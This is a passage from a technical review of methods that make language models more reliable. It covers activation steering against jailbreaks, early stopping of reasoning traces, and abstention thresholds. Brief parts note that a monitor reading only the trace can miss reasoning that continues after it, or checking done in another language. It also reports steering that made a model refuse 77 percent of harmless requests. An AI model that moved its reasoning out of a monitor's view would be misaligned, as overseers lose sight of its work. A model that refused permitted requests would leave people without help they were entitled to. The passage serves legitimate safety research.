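The gradient ∇b(h) is the direction in which b rises fastest, and k sets the strength of the rule. If b(h) is −2 and k is 0.5, the move must, to a first approximation, raise b by at least 1, half of the shortfall. In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues set k to 0.01, so the move must make up only 1 percent of the shortfall at each token. At that setting, the rule mostly stops the activation from moving further into the unsafe region.

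Operators can train separate barriers for different harms and combine them into one function that is positive only where every barrier is positive. With 14 barriers, one for each category of risk, the share of harmful answers from a small Qwen model fell from 22.8 percent to 0.9 percent. A single barrier reduced it to 4.7 percent on average.

Tran and colleagues prove that an activation inside the combined safe region stays there, and that one outside moves back toward it at an exponential rate. The proof's mathematical assumptions are that the barriers are smooth and that, over a single token, the activation moves roughly as a straight-line model predicts. The proof also assumes that the learned region matches what people mean by safe text. The theorem can't establish this, because it concerns activations at one layer and the barriers come from a limited set of labeled answers. Tran and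 colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Their results against jailbreaks suggest that much depends on that last assumption. Nine types of attack appeared in both the training data and the test, but with different harmful requests. A tenth, which adapts to the defended model, appeared only in the test. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Nine attack types: no defense | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defense | BarrierSteer |
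|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

The defense is nearly perfect against the familiar attacks. Against the adaptive attack, it works very well for Llama but leaves Gemma vulnerable more than half the time, with large differences between training runs. The same theorem applies in all eight cases, so the difference probably comes from how well each learned region covers the adaptive attack.

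BarrierSteer had little effect on general knowledge or overrefusal at this strength. The Qwen model's score in school mathematics fell from 25 to 13 percent, but it fell just as far with some other steering methods and at a tenth of the strength, so the test setup may be the cause. A stronger correction did clearer harm. Raising k from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success against Qwen from 25 to 3 percent, but the model then refused 77 percent of harmless requests in an overrefusal test, up from 29 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 56 to 38 percent.

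## Stopping a model's reasoning early

Damping, steering and capping change what a model computes at each step, while early stopping only limits how many steps it takes. This saves time and money, and it might also prevent errors, because a reasoning model sometimes reaches the right answer and then abandons it. In the dosing example, the model might reach 250 mg, then reason that the ceiling may not apply to children and end at 300 mg. Stopping the trace at 250 mg would prevent that error, but stopping it before the ceiling came up would still give 300 mg.

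### From checkpoint to forced answer

An early-stopping program examines a model's reasoning trace at checkpoints, such as every 512th token, a paragraph break or the word "Wait". If its measure of the model's readiness to answer passes a threshold, the program inserts the marker that normally closes the reasoning, and the model writes its final answer from the shortened trace. Otherwise, the model continues reasoning. The text before the stop is the same as it would be without the program, so researchers can test any stopping point on a finished trace. This kind of early stopping always yields an answer, unlike a halt that leaves the user with none. It also differs from the fixed-point halting of looped models because it acts on written text.

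Other methods shorten the trace by blocking words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which often introduce a check. Unlike stopping early, this changes the reasoning after the first blocked word, so the model may reach an answer that appears nowhere in the original trace.

### Three stopping signals

One signal for when to stop comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. To train the probe for a method called Thought Calibration, Nguyen and colleagues had each model solve mathematics problems, found a point in each trace where the model could already give a valid answer, and labeled the activations accordingly. The probe needs no extra text from the model at run time, so checking takes little compute. But it was trained only on mathematics problems, and may not recognize when the model can answer a question about a drug label.

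*NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stops a model's reasoning early without training a classifier. The method finds neurons that raise the probability of the closing marker and are most active late in a reasoning trace, then records how strongly they fire when the model ends its reasoning on its own. It stops a new trace when these neurons fire in a similar pattern and strongly enough. If the match is weaker, it only blocks reflection words temporarily. In the paper's main comparison of four models, this shortened traces by about 22 to 28 percent on average and left accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

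Another signal is agreement among trial answers. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Dynasor, which interrupts the model at fixed intervals, asks for an answer, and stops the reasoning when three in a row are the same. Waiting for several answers makes sense because a single one is unreliable. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counted about three changes of answer per trace that were soon reversed. But agreement doesn't help if the model hasn't yet reached the decisive step. Three trial answers taken between the multiplication and the ceiling would all be 300 mg.

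DEER, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed, uses the model's confidence in a short continuation. Whenever the model writes "Wait", DEER replaces the word with a request for the final answer. If the trial answer has n tokens, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the most likely token at each position, the confidence is their geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

DEER ends the reasoning if C is above 0.95. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and lets the model continue. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, C is about 0.94, so the model keeps reasoning. If the second probability is 0.95, C is about 0.97, and DEER stops it.

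In the original experiments, DEER shortened the output of three main models by 19 to 43 percent and raised their average accuracy by 0.9 to 5.0 points. Later tests were less favorable. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, Yang and colleagues found that DEER raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 70.0 to 76.7 percent, but Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the same model's accuracy from 68.9 to 56.7 percent.

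A difference in DEER's stopping rule might explain this. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 models are overconfident in their trial answers, so the original DEER also required the model to produce the closing marker itself after the trial answer. Using confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of the variants tested. If Liu and colleagues ran DEER without this requirement, it would have stopped too readily, and their runs did use fewer tokens. Either way, the result depends heavily on the model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

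### How often more reasoning loses a right answer

The case for early stopping as a reliability measure depends on how often models lose right answers by continuing. In 2025, Yang and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at various points and found that it answered some questions correctly only when stopped early. In one example, the model solved the problem in its first step, tried a second approach that gave a different result, and then compared the two without giving a final answer. Wu and colleagues found the same year that longer chains of thought did not consistently improve performance.

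Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish two kinds of overthinking. In verbose overthinking, the model reaches the right answer and keeps it, so the extra text is merely unnecessary. In harmful overthinking, it abandons a right answer and ends with a wrong one. To measure each kind, they split each reasoning trace at its line breaks, made the model answer after every piece, and noted where the first right answer appeared. They then calculated how accurate the model would be if an oracle, a hypothetical program that knows the right answers, always stopped it at that point.

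| Model and test | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% |

These gains are very large, but they probably overstate what early stopping could achieve. Qwen3's traces on GPQA had about 125 pieces on average, so the oracle had about that many chances to catch a right answer. If a model wavered among all four options of a multiple-choice question, the oracle would count a success every time. Caldarella and colleagues partly answer this objection with their image tests, where harmful overthinking affected 24 percent of solved questions with free-form answers and 11 percent of solved multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses should be rarer without a list of options, so guessing can't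 be the whole explanation. Another language model examined 4,842 of the harmful traces and attributed most of them to faulty logic or misread images and few to arithmetic.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the loss in a way that gives luck less room. They point out that a decision to stop should compare two probabilities at the same point in the trace:

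gain from stopping = P(the answer now is right) − P(the final answer will be right).

Suppose two reasoning traces each have a 50 percent chance of ending in a correct answer. If the model stopped now, its answer would have a 75 percent chance of being right in the first trace and a 25 percent chance in the second, so stopping raises the chance of a correct answer in the first and lowers it in the second. A probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be right gives both traces the same score, so the operator can't use it to decide which one to stop.

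In one experiment, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters gave a right answer to 379 mathematics problems at some checkpoint within its first 2,048 tokens. The model then continued four times from the first such checkpoint on each problem. Of these continuations, 3.6 percent ended with a wrong answer. The model kept the right answer all four times on 348 of the problems, and a few problems accounted for most of the wrong answers.

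They also explain why accuracy can seem to fall as traces get longer. Suppose a model is working on four problems and has the right answer to three. It then finishes two of those three. It has the right answer to one of the two still in progress, so accuracy among unfinished traces has fallen from 75 to 50 percent although no answer has changed. In their data, the small model's accuracy on unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changes in which traces remained lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while changes to the answers within the remaining traces raised it by 8.5.

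An oracle that stopped each trace at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by only 1.8 points in the small model and 2.5 in a larger one, far less than the 20 to 33 points in Caldarella and colleagues' tests. Harder questions don't seem to explain the gap. On olympiad problems, where the small model got only 48.8 percent right, it lost an early right answer on 3.8 percent. The spacing of the checkpoints probably matters more. Zhou, Rong and Lin asked for an answer every 512 tokens, and when they halved the spacing on 240 traces, the number of lost right answers rose from five to seven. Asking after every line break would catch many more answers that were right only briefly. The two studies also used different models, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the models.

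Another of their experiments shows that stopping a model early can turn a temporary mistake into its final answer. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a false correction into the trace, a sentence saying that there was an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2 percent of the time when they forced it to answer immediately, but 93.6 percent of the time when they let it continue, almost as often as without the false correction.

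### Ten methods on the same traces

An oracle that knows the answers shows the most that early stopping could gain, but a real program has to choose when to stop without knowing them. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an audit of ten methods for making this choice, tested on five models and eight benchmarks. Five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, one covers programming, and two test whether a model avoids or recognizes false statements.

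For a fair comparison of the methods, each model wrote one full reasoning trace per question, which was then replayed. At each checkpoint, a method could use only the text up to that point. When the method signalled a stop, the model wrote a final answer from there. The generated text counted for each method included its trial answers as well as the reasoning and the final answer.

The oracle in this audit tried a fixed set of reasoning budgets for each question and chose the smallest one that gave a correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For the programming test, Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that need complete trial answers, because each trial answer would be a whole program.

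| Method | Stopping signal | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | – | 38.1 | 38.5 | 53.6 |
| Full reasoning | – | 82.4 | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| Statistical Early Stopping | Uncertainty statistics | 82.4 | 51.4 | 60.9 |
| PUMA | Trial answers and the preceding trace | 79.9 | – | 60.5 |
| DEER | Confidence in a short continuation | 77.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
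| EntroCut | Entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 59.5 |
| Answer Convergence | Agreement among trial answers | 74.1 | – | 60.9 |
| Dynasor | Agreement among trial answers | 70.9 | – | 61.0 |
| DTSR-1 | The model's own rating of its readiness | 70.4 | 46.4 | 60.0 |
| Thought Calibration | Probe on activations | 66.1 | 45.8 | 60.2 |
| CoDE-Stop | Changes in confidence | 60.1 | 42.4 | 59.3 |
| TERMINATOR | Larger learned module on activations | 45.0 | 41.0 | 54.9 |
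| Oracle | Knows the right answer | 89.4 | 62.4 | 70.3 |

None of the methods beat full reasoning in mathematics and science. Statistical Early Stopping matched its accuracy but used about as much computation as the unmodified model. DEER scored 5 points lower than full reasoning, and TERMINATOR scored 37 points lower. The results also varied by model. On the same tests, DEER lowered Gemma 4 E4B's score by less than 2 points but Qwen3.5-4B's by almost 12. On factuality, Qwen3.5-4B got 46.5 percent right with DEER, less than the 52.4 percent it got with no reasoning.

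Nguyen and colleagues score each method on both accuracy and token use by multiplying two fractions. The first is the method's improvement in accuracy over direct answers, divided by the oracle's improvement. The second is the oracle's token count divided by the method's, capped at 1. If direct answers are right 40 percent of the time, the oracle 90 percent and a method 75 percent, the method achieves 70 percent of the possible improvement. If it also uses twice as many tokens as the oracle, its score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. In mathematics and science, the best score for each model ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. In programming, the best score was below 0.15 for every model except Gemma, and on factuality it fell to 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B. A rule that stopped when enough of the methods agreed didn't do consistently better than the best single method.

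The gap between the methods and the oracle is partly an artifact, because the oracle can choose among several attempts at each question. One of the factuality tests has only two possible answers, so two independent random guesses would include the right one 75 percent of the time. No stopping rule could recover that part of the oracle's advantage. But the methods mostly lost accuracy compared with full reasoning, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

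Smaller studies had similar results. Zhou, Rong and Lin tried 44 settings on their small model, and none improved accuracy while using less computation. A rule based on agreement cut the average trace from 2,808 to 1,625 tokens, but accuracy fell from 77.3 to 65.5 percent. Caldarella and colleagues tested a similar rule on questions with images. Stopping after five matching answers halved the length of the traces, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent. The rule often stopped a model after it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one but before it could recover.

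### Why stopping too early was the commonest failure

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether models really lose right answers or only seem to because their answers are partly random. They chose stopping points at random, so that the result wouldn't depend on any particular stopping method, and had the model answer eight times from each point. They measured reversal as the average drop in accuracy from an earlier point to a later one, over all pairs of points, with a rise counted as zero. For example, a model might be right 6 times out of 8 at an early point, 8 times at a middle point and 5 times at a late one. Its accuracy drops by 12.5 percentage points from early to late and 37.5 from middle to late, and the rise from early to middle counts as zero, so the reversal is about 16.7 points.

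Chance alone would produce some reversals. Nguyen and colleagues therefore fitted the best-fitting sequence of probabilities that never falls, simulated answers from it, and subtracted the average simulated reversal from the observed one. The excess was 1.17 percentage points on average, and 3.55 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Continuing to reason therefore does lose some right answers, and methods that assume accuracy can only rise with more reasoning are mistaken. But the effect is small compared with the benefit of reasoning, which raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 38.1 to 82.4 percent in mathematics and science.

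Nguyen and colleagues sorted failed stops into three groups. In the first, the method stopped before the model had reached a reliable answer. In the second, the method let the model continue past a right answer that it never recovered. In the third, the trace was noisy, switching between right and wrong at least ten times. Stopping too early was the most common failure for most methods, especially TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop. One reason is that most stopping signals indicate whether a model has settled on an answer, which can happen well before it has done the work needed to get the answer right. The other two kinds of trace were less common, but methods often failed on them.

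Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured how much accuracy is lost by stopping a model once its answer has settled. On 387 questions, mostly school mathematics, a small Qwen3 model reasoned until four trial answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model finish. Ending the reasoning at the same point but letting the model write out its answer lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, perhaps because the model could still do some of the work as it wrote.

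Stopping a model's reasoning early need not cause many extra errors. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a program that accepted intermediate answers cut the average time per question by 34 percent, while the number of right answers out of 768 fell only from 654 to 652. The program accepted 25 wrong answers, but the model would have corrected only two of them by continuing. An operator should therefore check both how many accepted answers were wrong and how many of those the model would have corrected.

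### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Inserting the closing marker early can also fail to end the reasoning. The marker normally appears when the model is about to answer, and if a program inserts it at an unusual point, the model may continue deriving and checking in the answer itself. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B sometimes kept reasoning after the marker.

Nguyen and colleagues searched final answers for signs of continued reasoning, including renewed thinking markers and words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". When they stopped Qwen3.5-4B early in its trace, nearly half the answers contained at least one of these signs. The rate peaked at about a fifth for Gemma 4 E4B and was almost zero for gpt-oss-20b. The rate for Qwen3.5-4B rose again at late stopping points, so allowing more reasoning did not always reduce it. The word list is imprecise because "actually"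 also occurs in ordinary answers.

In such cases the bound limits the trace but not the reasoning. An operator who counts only the tokens in the trace would overestimate the savings, and a monitoring program that reads only the trace would miss whatever the model worked out afterward. The nurse might also see an answer that begins with one dose and ends with another.

### Right answers with weaker support

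Early stopping can also leave a right answer without the reasoning that justifies it. If a program ends the dosing trace after the multiplication and the model still answers 250 mg, the answer is correct on an accuracy test. But a pharmacist checking the dose against the trace would find only the calculation that gives 300 mg.

To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues had a separate language model score how well the retained reasoning supported the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. The table gives the average scores for correct answers, first with full reasoning and then with DEER.

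| Model | GPQA | Programming | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2 → 66.3 | 88.4 → 82.8 | 89.4 → 79.1 | 88.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9 → 90.3 | 90.2 → 83.7 | 95.8 → 85.1 | 90.8 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.2 → 87.7 | 93.8 → 86.6 | 93.1 → 85.6 | 93.7 → 66.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 → 70.6 | 66.8 → 62.9 | 89.1 → 83.2 | 87.2 → 63.7 |

Every score fell, though DEER generally did better here than the other methods. With TERMINATOR, the score for gpt-oss-20b's right answers on GPQA dropped to 25.3. This is a hidden failure in the report's sense only if someone relies on the trace. For example, the traces would be less useful to a hospital that keeps them so staff can review decisions, but a user who needs only the answer would lose nothing.

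Full reasoning also has gaps, which early stopping doesn't cause. Among outputs that scored below 50, the judge attributed 36.1 percent to insufficient derivation with full reasoning and 38.8 percent with DEER. Contradictions between the reasoning and the answer made up 49.0 and 54.4 percent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the shortfall comes from the models themselves. However, these percentages describe the kinds of fault among poor outputs, not how often poor outputs occur, so they don't offset the lower scores in the table. TERMINATOR differed clearly from both, with insufficient derivation in 71.7 percent of its poor outputs.

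A mistake in the trace does not always mean that the answer lacks support. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended with a right answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two of them, where the model was right by luck. None of the 24 errors was visible from the final answer. An operator who wants to know whether early stopping has weakened the reasoning has to look at the traces, and even a sound trace may not describe how the model actually computed its answer.

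### Shortening the trace without ending it

Since models sometimes correct a settled answer, it might be better to keep the reasoning going and remove only the unnecessary checks. Vitenko tried to do this with a steering method called VERS. It relies on a pair of models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other rebuilds an activation from a description. The method has four steps:

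1. Take a single trace and find the places where the model is about to express doubt. Vitenko used a trace with 35 of them.
2. Have the first model describe the activation at each place. The description ends with a prediction of the coming text, such as a question about a possible mistake.
3. Replace this prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, rebuild activations from both versions, and take the difference.
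4. Average the differences into one direction, and add it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

At full strength, the added vector is as long as the activation, so the change is large. Yet on the full GSM8K test set, it shortened the small Qwen3 model's output by 45.8 percent and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. A prompt that asked the model to be concise shortened the output by 34.9 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. On 400 harder mathematics questions, Vitenko compared VERS with DEER, two ways of blocking doubt words, and SEAL, an earlier steering method that also discourages reflection.

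| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| Doubt words blocked everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| Doubt words blocked only where VERS acts | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| SEAL | 18.6% | −1.8 |

At full strength, VERS saved less than DEER and was about as accurate. At half strength, it lost less accuracy than either way of blocking words, and saved nearly as much as blocking them everywhere. In the experiment with settled answers, when the small model continued with VERS instead of stopping, its later reasoning was 75 percent shorter and its accuracy changed by −0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

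The advantage disappears on hard problems. On mathematics competition problems, VERS lowered the small model's accuracy by 7.0 points and saved only 14.1 percent of tokens. Three larger models, the biggest with 235 billion parameters, lost between 3.2 and 5.6 points. Vitenko suspects that VERS removes checks needed to solve these problems, though other effects of the steering could also be responsible.

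It was difficult to tell the useful checks from the rest. In 1,000 traces, only 1.8 percent of the model's episodes of doubt changed a wrong answer to a right one, while 41 percent left a right answer unchanged. A probe could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to start (AUROC 0.84). But when Vitenko used the probe to suspend the steering at those moments, accuracy was no better than with random suspensions, and the savings were smaller.

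The measure of doubt can also mislead, because Vitenko counted only English expressions of doubt. VERS removed about 90 percent of the paragraphs that began with them, but on competition problems at full strength, the small model switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its runs. Blocking English doubt words could also cause this switch, and in one example the model kept checking its work in Chinese. In such a case, the reported doubt falls even though the checking continues.

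### Changing the model only to test it

In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) decide whether to stop a model's reasoning by temporarily changing its activations. They first looked for activations in the last eight layers that encourage the model to continue after it has given an answer but aren't important for completing the answer. Suppressing these permanently did not reliably save tokens, because they could be useful later in the trace, but suppressing them for a single prediction gave useful information about whether to stop.

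When the model states an answer, the program computes the stop margin, which is the score of the closing marker minus the highest score of any other token. If the margin is zero or more, the model was about to stop, and the program returns the answer. Otherwise, the program suppresses the 256 chosen activations and computes the margin again, then does the same with two random sets of equal size. It stops the trace if suppressing the chosen set gives a margin at least 6 higher than either random set does, and if neither random set changes the original margin by more than 0.75.

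Suppose the margin is −8. Suppressing the chosen activations raises it to 1, while suppressing the two random sets instead gives −7.8 and −8.3. The difference between the chosen set's margin and the higher of the random sets' margins is 1 − (−7.8) = 8.8, and the random sets change the original margin by at most 0.3, so the program returns the answer. If the test had failed, the model would have resumed from its saved, unaltered state.

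The program used this test to stop 86 of 512 attempts at mathematics problems, all with right answers. The test caused none of the 428 attempts that would have succeeded without it to fail, and it corrected six that would have failed. Because it is cautious, it saved only 2.6 percent of the reasoning tokens. A stricter version for multiple-choice questions saved about 1.1 percent, again with no observed harm.

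In that second experiment, however, 71 of the 190 answers the test accepted were wrong. Most would have stayed wrong if the model had continued, so stopping early did little harm, but the test failed to detect the errors. The signal's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.502, almost exactly chance. Qi and Jiang therefore treat it as a measure of how settled the model's answer is, not whether it is correct. For high-stakes uses, they recommend adding calibrated abstention and a reliable fallback.

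## Abstention: when withholding an answer is the better choice

Once a model has settled on a wrong answer, further reasoning may not correct it, but the operator can still withhold the answer from a nurse using the model. This helps if the answer is likely enough to be wrong and the nurse has a better source to consult.

### What counts as abstention

A system abstains when it withholds an answer because the answer may be wrong, and passes the case to a fallback. Many researchers use the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), for example, includes expressions of uncertainty, conflicting conclusions and refusals of harmful requests. These can look alike, but they call for different decisions.

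A system asked how much of a drug would kill someone should refuse even if it knows the answer, since a correct answer might do more harm than a wrong one. Hedging still gives the answer, but with a qualification. A request for clarification, such as asking for a child's weight before giving a dose, keeps the case with the same model and may make the question easier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat such a request as a way of abstaining, although no fallback has taken over at that point. Deferral specifies who decides next. Referring a nurse to a pharmacist, for example, is an abstention with a good fallback, which the nurse would have to find if the model only said "I don't know."

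Suppose a nurse's screen reads "250 mg (40% confident)". This is not an abstention, because the nurse may still act on the number. An accurate label can help a nurse who knows how to use it, but the nurse must still decide whether 40 percent is good enough. If the hospital counted labeled answers as withheld, a wrong dose could reach a child without appearing in the error count.

Suppose the model answers, "The dose should suit the child's weight and follow the label." This can't be wrong, but it doesn't give a dose. It isn't an abstention, because the model hasn't passed the case to anyone else. Counting it as a right answer would let a model reach perfect accuracy by giving only vague answers. To avoid this, the hospital can decide in advance that only a specific dose counts as an answer and record anything vaguer as a failure to answer.

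The method used to identify abstentions can change results considerably. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) scored one model's replies with two methods, both giving 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. One method judged abstention from a reply's content, and the other looked for an abstention phrase in its first sentence. This difference alone changed the average score by 0.27.

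### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r. On average, answering is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while abstaining is worth r. The system should therefore answer when p is at least r. If the two are equal, either choice is as good.

The value r depends on the fallback. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usefulness of handing over to a human expert or a more capable model, and applies the same comparison while the model is still writing. Suppose the pharmacist is right 98 percent of the time, but the delay reduces the value by 0.18. Then r is 0.80, and the model should give an answer that has a 90 percent chance of being right, even though the pharmacist is more accurate. At night, when the pharmacist can't be reached, r might fall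 to 0.2, and the same model should answer nearly everything. The value can also vary between questions, because the pharmacist may struggle with the same ones as the model.

A wrong dose is usually worse than no dose. If a wrong answer is worth −L instead of 0, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L, and the system should answer when

p ≥ (r + L) / (1 + L).

If abstaining is worth 0, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. If the penalty is 3 and abstaining is worth 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.8. Kalai and colleagues point out that penalizing errors and rewarding abstention are equivalent ways to set a threshold. For example, a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining leads to the same decisions as a reward of 0.75 with no penalty.

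School exams have long used such penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, mentions India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. A quarter-point penalty gives a threshold of 0.2, the chance of guessing right among five options. Most AI benchmarks give no penalty for errors and no credit for abstaining, so the threshold is zero and a model gets its best score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey use this right-or-wrong scoring.

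The rule dates from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system that did best overall. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow worked out the best rule both for a fixed cost per rejection and for a limit on the share of rejected cases. Chow returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and researchers now call the result Chow's rule. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the machine should reject a case when the chance of error on it is greater than d, which is the same rule as before with d = 1 − r.

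If the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer, the classifier answers when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above this threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice.

An error in the estimated probability matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Telling a model the scoring rule doesn't solve this problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate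 its chance of being right.

### Coverage, accuracy and the importance of ranking

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, c, the share of questions answered, and usually raises selective accuracy, the share of given answers that are right.

Suppose 600 of the hospital's 1,000 dosing questions are easy and 400 are hard, and the model gets 95 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones right. It gives 730 right answers in all, as before. The table compares several ways of withholding 400 answers.

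| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 730 | 270 | 100% | 73% |
| Withhold the 400 hard questions | 570 | 30 | 60% | 95% |
| Withhold 400 at random | 438 | 162 | 60% | 73% |
| Withhold 400 easy questions | 350 | 250 | 60% | 58% |
| Withhold all 270 wrong answers and 130 right ones | 600 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

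Coverage is the same in the last four rows, so the differences in accuracy come entirely from which answers the system withholds. Withholding answers at random still reduces wrong answers from 270 to 162. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, can fall even if the system is no better at deciding what to withhold.

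They also derive a formula that separates the effects. If abstention leaves the model's answers unchanged, it reduces to

error rate among answered questions = (e − (1 − c)g) / c,

where e is the error rate without abstention and g is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. When the hospital withholds the hard questions, g is 0.6 and the error rate is (0.27 − 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.05. With random withholding, g is only 0.27, and the error rate stays at 0.27.

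To compare systems fairly, Zhang and colleagues set them to the same coverage. In their example, one model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The first hallucinates less and the second gives more right answers, but we can't tell from this which is better at withholding wrong answers, because the second might also reach 99 percent if it answered only its most confident 5 percent.

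Higher selective accuracy doesn't always justify the lost coverage. If r is 0.5, withholding answers to the 400 hard questions gives a total value of 570 + 400 × 0.5 = 770, which is more than the 730 from answering everything. If r is 0.3, the total is only 690. The two choices are equally good at r = 0.4, the model's accuracy on the hard questions, as the threshold rule predicts.

Returns also diminish as the threshold rises, because the next answers withheld are those just above it, which are increasingly likely to be right. If the probabilities are accurate, about 40 of the next 100 answers withheld near a threshold of 0.6 would have been wrong, compared with 5 of 100 near 0.95. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) attributes this relation to Chow. An operator who can trust the probabilities can also use the relation to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected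 at each threshold, without checking any answers.

A hospital that doesn't know how to put a number on r could instead require that at most 5 percent of the answers given be wrong, or decide that the pharmacist can handle 400 referrals. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a fixed cost, a target error rate and a target coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which answers the cases with the lowest risk of error. The only complication is that when several cases have the same risk, the rule may have to answer a random selection of them. If the hospital accepted a 10 percent error rate, it could answer all 600 easy questions and a random 60 of the hard ones, which would give 594 right answers out of 660.

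### Confidence that ranks well but means the wrong thing

A threshold needs a confidence score. A simple one is the probability the model assigns to its top answer. Others include agreement among several answers and the output of a probe. The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. In Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, a network sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When it answered 60 percent of cases, its error rate was 10 percent using the top probability, and more than 20 percent using a score based on how much the output varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network.

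If a score is calibrated, 80 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Calibration is separate from ranking. If the hospital's model reported 73 percent confidence on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores wouldn't separate the easy questions from the hard ones. Scores of 99 percent on the easy questions and 80 percent on the hard ones would rank them correctly but be badly overconfident.

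To meet a target coverage, the system only needs to rank questions well, because it can answer the 600 with the highest scores. The rule that p must be at least r also requires calibrated scores. If r is 0.75, the overconfident model would answer the hard questions, although it gets only 40 percent of them right. The operator can fix this by measuring the model's accuracy on labeled questions and correcting its scores of 0.8 to 0.4. This correction can't help the model that reports 73 percent every time, because its scores don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

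### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator who sets a threshold on labeled questions might simply be lucky with those questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv provide a procedure that allows for this:

1. Choose a target error rate and an acceptable probability δ of missing it.
2. Run the model on m labeled questions, called the calibration set, and sort its answers by confidence.
3. Choose a candidate threshold and count the wrong answers above it.
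4. Find the highest true error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that count.
5. Lower the threshold if this upper limit is below the target, and raise it otherwise.
6. Repeat until the search ends at a threshold whose upper limit is close to the target.

For n answered questions with k errors, the upper limit b solves

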